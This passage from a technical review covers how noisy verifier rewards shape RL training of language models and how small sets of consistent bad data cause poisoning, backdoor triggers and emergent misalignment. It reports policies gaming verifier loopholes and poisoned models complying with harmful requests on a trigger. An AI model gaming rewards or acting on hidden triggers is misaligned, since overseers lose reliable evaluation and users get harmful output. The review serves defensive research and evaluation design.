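All of this assumes that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain stock phrase and 10% of other wrong answers. If one wrong answer in nine contains the phrase, FP is still 0.2 on average and J is still 0.5. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets a reward of 1, while a right answer gets 0.7 on average. Once the policy always uses the phrase, FP is 1 and J is −0.3.

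### Normalizing rewards within a group

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ. The subtraction removes FP. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division changes the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from J to J/σ. If the verifier accepts a share q of the answers, then σ = √(q(1 − q)).

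With clean rewards, the standard deviation σ is small when nearly all answers are right, so dividing by σ magnifies the few differences that remain. Random errors keep σ large and prevent this. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the normalized reward gap between right and wrong answers is half its clean size at 50% accuracy, but only 31% of it at 90% accuracy and 11% at 99%.

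Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation for a problem with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer gives a larger slowdown late in training. With these error rates, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with clean rewards, and from 50% to 99% about five times as many.

### Testing the change of direction

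To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped each verdict from a trusted set of unit tests independently, at chosen rates, and used no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the model solved at the first attempt after training. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

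| FP | FN | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The model barely improved at J = 0, and its accuracy collapsed at −0.1.

The collapse was faster than the theory predicts, though. Speed should depend on the size of J, yet the model lost 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and gained at most 3.2 at J = 0.3 in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and gives a reward of zero. Correct answers that run too long would then add false negatives and lower J further.

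At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Normalization may explain this, since at the model's starting accuracy J/σ is about 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result that error falls faster late in training when there are no false negatives, but that would favour the run with only false positives, which did worse.

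The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as clean rewards, so noise changes only the speed of learning. The experiment doesn't show this, because training stopped while the scores were still several points apart.

### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues proposed two corrections in October 2025 for verifiers with known error rates. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward with

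(observed reward − FP) / J.

With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. Right answers average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. As with the corrected DPO loss, dividing by J magnifies random variation, so the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

The forward correction needs only FN. It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected answers a weight of FN − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in this example. The average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, so the gap is still J, and the expected update is J times the clean gradient.

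However, the uncorrected reward already has this property. The forward weights are the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FN, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. If the error rates are uniform, the corrections must help in other ways. The backward correction restores the reward's size relative to the KL penalty, and the forward correction changes how much the updates vary from batch to batch. GRPO's normalization would cancel either correction, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the update. Some of the benefit could therefore come from leaving out the normalization.

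They tested the corrections on mathematics with four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With artificial noise, both corrections brought performance close to that of training on clean rewards. The forward correction also helped when false negatives depended on the answer's format, a case the theory does not cover. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

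Fixing the verdicts directly may work about as well. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues sent a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The forward correction also uses a second model, but only to estimate FN from a sample of rejections.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou proposed a similar correction in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when reward models graded the answers. The method needs a set of labelled answers to estimate how often the reward model is wrong.

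### Evidence that training tolerates errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they made a new random draw each time a prompt came up and, with probability p, flipped every test result for all 16 answers.

With clean rewards, the model scored 0.890 on average at two late checkpoints. This average fell by less than 1 percentage point at flip rates up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems. At the best checkpoints, the score was 8.3 points lower than with clean rewards at a 40% flip rate and 30.1 points lower at 50%.

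At a flip rate of 50%, J is 0, but the best score still rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. The flips did not affect the −0.25 reward for an answer with no code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. Better formatting may also explain some of the improvement at lower flip rates.

Flipping the rewards of a whole group together is also a mild form of noise. If all 16 answers are right, their rewards stay equal after a flip, so the group still produces no update. If some answers are right and others wrong, a flip reverses the whole update, but most updates still point the right way as long as the flip probability p is below one half. If each answer's verdict instead flips independently with probability 10%, 81% of groups with 16 right answers contain at least one correct answer marked wrong, and training then makes those answers less likely.

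The next table compares the final scores for four ways of flipping 10% of the results. The second model, GLM4 9B, has 9 billion parameters.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers to a prompt | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers to a prompt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
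| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips that affected single answers lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but both models did worse when the noise disturbed comparisons within a group.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each result comes from one run.

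The revised paper does not recommend prioritizing precision, meaning that accepted answers should be correct, although Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advising it. In the paper's test of unequal error rates, one random draw decided whether a whole group got false negatives, and another decided whether it got false positives. Apart from the format penalty, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of updates unchanged, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse.

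Experiments in mathematics gave similar results. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. When the rewards for 50% of questions were flipped, the model learned nothing, as expected when J = 0.

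*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so they cannot have taught the model which answers were right. The gains mostly vanished on newer problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

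Researchers still disagree about why the scores rose. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the policy, which may strengthen the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third study found gains in other models as well and argued that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. The result shows that a test score can rise without useful rewards, but not that a verifier with J = 0 is good enough.

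### Evidence that wrong reference answers do damage

Shao and colleagues had also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its MATH-500 score came within 5 points of the score from clean training. Zhu and Kang rechecked those references, which were the model's own rejected answers. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then compared the references with the list using a symbolic checker and a second model. They removed the references that proved correct, the 16.4% mentioned earlier, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong references.

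The repaired dataset may not be entirely wrong either. In a first sample of 20 references, 8 were correct, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%. However, Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in a final manual check of 100 of the model's judgements.

The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the repaired data than after training on clean data. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked at least as well as training on the repaired data. The wrong references therefore seem to have taught the model nothing useful beyond formatting, even though its score on a single attempt was higher than before training.

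When the model had several attempts at each problem, training on wrong references left it up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. Its answers to AIME problems were also about 30% shorter than after clean training. Zhu and Kang attribute this to the wrong references being mistakes the model already tended to make, which let it earn rewards easily and gave it less incentive to explore. Its average training reward was 149% higher than on clean data.

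With half the references wrong, none of five alternatives to standard GRPO improved on it by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The five included Cai and colleagues' forward correction, using the true noise rate.

The strongest evidence concerns accidental human errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. Models trained on the original queries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. The forward correction did not reliably help here either, and on one model it did much worse than standard GRPO.

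### Why a fixed wrong answer is different

J can be calculated for each problem separately. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so FN = 1. It accepts a wrong answer only if it matches the key. For that problem,

J = 1 − FP − 1 = −FP,

where FP is the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is 0 if the model never produces the answer in the key and negative if it sometimes does. It can't be positive.

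Flipping 20% of rewards at random gives J = 0.6 on every problem, where J is the rate at which correct answers are rewarded minus the rate at which incorrect answers are rewarded. Training therefore favors the correct answer as the model revisits each problem. If 20% of problems have wrong answer keys instead, J is 1 on the other 80% and zero or less on the problems with wrong keys.

Averaging over problems hides the difference between those with correct keys and those with wrong ones. Suppose half the keys are wrong and 30% of wrong answers match them. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, the average FP is 0.15, the average FN is 0.5 and the average J is 0.35. Training moves in the right direction on the half with correct keys and in the wrong direction on the other, but the average J suggests slow progress on both. A correction that uses one FN rate for all problems cannot reverse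 the direction of training on the half with wrong keys.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, using strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive noise and wrong answers it gave during training as active noise.

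Even inactive noise reduced the gains from training. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8 before training and rose to 44.5 with 10% of references replaced, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. The model earns no reward on problems with these replaced references, so it has fewer problems to learn from.

Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong references, because what the model learned from the problems with right references also helped it with the others. Yang and colleagues use this to repair the references. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent, that answer replaces the reference. With 50% inactive noise, the repair raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the level at 10% noise. Averaged over noise rates from 10% to 90%, the gain was 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9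 with active noise.

Their theorem gives a condition for this early progress. Let G_c and G_n be the average strength of the updates from right and wrong references, and let γ measure how much learning on one problem helps with another. The right answer gains on the wrong one if the share of wrong references is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

With updates of equal strength, the limit is one half for γ = 1 and one third for γ = 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the model initially assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong reference. This is doubtful for many of Zhu and Kang's references, which come from the model's own mistakes. Where the mistake is also the model's most common answer, the repair method would leave it in place.

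Inactive noise can still do harm in practice. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though a model should rarely match a random number. This is possibly because normalization magnifies rare matches. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, its normalized reward is about 3.9, so even a few lucky guesses produce large updates.

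Wrong verdicts that repeat are not always destructive either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the original MBPP tests, which accept about 15% of the programs that a more thorough test set rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that training with these tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by 0.2. False acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. A leaky test still accepts correct programs, so J stays positive unless the policy learns to write incorrect programs that pass.

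Policies do learn to exploit a loophole when it is easy to find. In a controlled study of arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. A loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect. Using a trusted verifier at every tenth step slowed the damage in the milder cases, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, phrases that announce reasoning easily misled a language-model judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

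| Error on one problem | Reward for a right answer | Average reward for a wrong answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong key that the model never matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key that 30% of wrong answers match | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tests that accept 15% of wrong programs | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Loophole that the policy always uses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides studied different kinds of noise, and these calculations support them. The calculations also show that fixed errors are not worse at every rate. Zhu and Kang's models lost a few points when half the references were wrong, while Plesner and colleagues' model lost 30 when half of its groups were flipped. Wrong references leave the other half of the problems intact, whereas flips at 50% remove the information from all of them. The two papers' results hardly conflict at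 10% noise, since a loss of 1.5 points is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results.

The explanation is incomplete, because random errors have sometimes done more harm than J predicts. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Plesner and colleagues did not test wrong reference answers, and Zhu and Kang did not test random flips. Their models, tasks and measures also differed, so it is unknown how much effect the kind of noise has on its own.

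## Experiments with small amounts of consistent bad data

Bad examples that are consistent with one another can change a model far more than the same number of random errors. A few hundred of these consistent examples can determine what a model does on certain prompts, even when clean examples outnumber them by many thousands to one.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The largest experiments of this kind were on pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger, and they repeated each training run three times. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

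With the standard amount of training data for each model size, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, with no clear effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the models still produced normal text.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

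They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to a formula fitted to those results, 80% success requires about 30 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They acknowledge that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one may not hold outside the range they tested.

### Why this does not contradict the bounds

If 90 examples raise the probability of a German reply from near 0 to 80%, a Lipschitz constant for prompts with the trigger must be at least 9 in the dataset of 1,000 examples and at least 890 in the dataset of 100,000, so no single constant works for every dataset size. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they give a constant only for the average over prompts, not for the worst prompt.

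The difference comes from the contamination weight w(x), the share of training examples for prompt x that come from the bad data. Prompts with the trigger appear only in the bad data, so w = 1 on those prompts however small the noise rate ε is. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the average output change can stay below ε.

The clean examples that Souly and colleagues added in the Llama experiment were harmless instructions. Every dataset also had as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so bad data always made up half of the examples with harmful requests. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the effect of the poisoned examples, but it didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

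By itself, the weight would suggest that one poisoned document is enough, yet 100 were too few. A model that stops after limited training doesn't match the frequencies in its data exactly, and here the stability bounds are more informative. The one for a convex loss is 2G(k/n) times the sum of the step sizes. In one pass through the data with a fixed learning rate α and batches of B examples, the step sizes add up to αn/B, and the bound becomes

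2G · (k/n) · (αn/B) = 2Gkα/B.

Adding clean data lowers the noise rate but increases the number of training steps in the same proportion, so the dataset size n cancels and the bound depends on the number of bad examples, not on their share. The bound also decreases as the learning rate decreases. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The loss of a language model is not convex, so the bound agrees with this result only qualitatively.

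The order of the data also matters, and none of these formulas includes it. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the attack's effect on Llama.

### When clean data strengthen the effect

Clean data can also make bad examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but the prompts all contained the same user name. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists from the model without the German instruction, using prompts with other names or none, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of questions containing the original name and to none of the others.

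Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and training on 20 times as many lists produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers were most common when 30% of the data came from the German-speaking model, and there were none at 0% or 100%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell from the first set alone whether the hidden trait belongs to the task or to the name, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. In their simplified regression model, the share of the trait that the trained model shows is

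1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples transmit 3% of the trait alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples the share can't exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

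The formula can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The general lesson is better supported, because Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with other traits and in an image classifier. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may find nothing, then see the unwanted behaviour after mixing it with good data.

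Diluting bad data with clean data does sometimes work. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which attacks on preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. However, Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so the 5% threshold may reflect a minimum number of poisoned examples.

### Narrow training that spreads

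In the attacks above, the bad behaviour appears on prompts that share a feature with the bad data. Emergent misalignment is a wider change, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer also produces harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

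In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not have this effect.

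These first experiments do not test the bounds, because every training answer was bad. Relative to a dataset with correct answers, ε is 1, so a bound proportional to ε allows almost any change. Experiments that vary the share of bad answers are more relevant.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and mixed correct answers with incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice but not until 75% for code. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active.

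In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding, finance, health and law, also with 6,000 examples, to look for a threshold of bad data. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers in three incompatible ways. According to the abstract, accuracy in the subject falls dramatically but moral alignment does not. The results section reports both effects as insignificant, while the discussion reports that dangerous and misaligned answers increase by an order of magnitude.

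Ouyang and colleagues could not have located such a threshold with this design. They tested only 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% wrong answers. Their 0% point is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so a drop between 0% and 10% could come from fine-tuning itself. The original model also gave at most one dangerous answer per 100 questions in each subject, which makes a tenfold increase hard to measure. By their description of the curves, accuracy outside coding changes most between 75% and 90% wrong answers, and alignment suffers noticeably only above 75%, except in coding, where it does not change.

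When most of the data were wrong, models trained on subtle errors kept more of their accuracy than models trained on obvious ones, but were less aligned in finance and law. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors. Part of that difference arose because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

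A percentage measured on a dataset of 6,000 examples may not apply to datasets of other sizes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) gave a slightly higher rate, while training on 1% had little effect in a single pass. Paulo and colleagues left out the other examples instead of replacing them with good advice, so the experiment measures how many bad examples are enough on their own to cause misalignment, not what share would cause it in an otherwise clean dataset.

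The rate also depended on which examples were used, not only on the number or share of bad ones. It ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was selected. Removing the 20% ranked highest by influence estimates lowered the rate from 45% to 40%, and removing the 20% ranked lowest raised it to almost 55%.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

The kind of clean data in a mixture also affects where misalignment appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, combined insecure code with ordinary chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the prompt required the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90% insecure code. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code.

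The contamination weight fits this pattern. The chat data covered prompts like the standard test questions, while only the insecure examples covered prompts that looked like code. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so their data didn't cover ordinary questions, and they found mild misalignment on such questions when 75% of the mix was insecure. The two groups used different graders and data, so coverage may not fully explain the difference.

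Wang and colleagues restored normal scores in a model fine-tuned on bad data by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after further training on 10,000 benign chat examples, a model could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers to prompts with features of code.

### Misalignment without bad answers

Fine-tuning data can also cause harm when every answer in it is acceptable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers about settings where choosing by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models questions about people, such as ones on workplace fairness. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Training on advice to share research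 data similarly led the models to recommend sharing app users' private data.

An audit would find a noise rate of zero in these datasets, because a judging model had already removed the few misaligned answers. This does not contradict the theorems, because their ε counts changed examples, whether good or bad. The theorems compare the results of training on two datasets and do not guarantee that either produces a good model.

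Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the test questions in the privacy experiment lowered the rate of misaligned answers but left it well above the original models' rate. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help in that experiment either, but adding good answers about privacy removed the problem.

### What coverage does not explain

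Coverage cannot explain why insecure code changes answers about money or politics. GPT-4o had already learned to answer such questions acceptably, and none of the insecure examples contained them. Across all its training data, the contamination weight on those questions would be close to zero. The formula assumes that a model learns each group of prompts separately and from all its data at once. Fine-tuning violates both assumptions because it comes last and changes parameters the model uses for every prompt.

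Wang and colleagues propose that a pretrained model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice on cars, so training on such advice can reduce the loss by strengthening that character, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects. They tested this by changing the network's internal activity directly. Strengthening the feature associated with toxic characters made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

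Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. They ranked the model's attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every copy. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 39% to 23% in the medical one, though this final test used only nine prompts.

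These findings help explain the spread, but they don't let us predict its size from a dataset. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The experiments that varied the amount of bad data used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may respond differently.

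### What ordinary tests miss

General tests would have missed most of these changes. The table compares how often the unwanted behaviour appeared in answers to prompts related to the training data and in answers to general prompts.

| Training data | Model | Related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists with a hidden trait and 100,000 clean lists (Clarke and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 0% |
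| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| 1,000 acceptable answers about choosing by sex (Bakman and colleagues) | Four models | 29.2–51.1% | 0–1.8% |

A poisoned model can even have higher average accuracy than an unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples with and without 100 poisoned ones. On 100 easy science questions, the poisoned model scored 75% and the unpoisoned one 50%, perhaps because the poisoned model's training data were more varied.

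To find such changes, developers need test prompts that resemble each part of the training data, especially parts with few clean examples. They also need prompts on neighbouring subjects, because the harm may appear there, as it did with animal breeding and workplace fairness. Hidden triggers are harder to find because developers cannot write a test for a phrase they do not know about.

A percentage limit on bad data gives little protection against a fixed number of consistent bad examples. Even if a random sample of 500 examples contains no bad ones, 0.6% of the dataset could still be bad. In a dataset of 100,000, that would be 600 examples, and 90 were enough to change GPT-3.5's behaviour at that size. Certificates avoid this problem because their limit is a number of examples, k, but for language models trained on preferences, the largest certified k is only nine.
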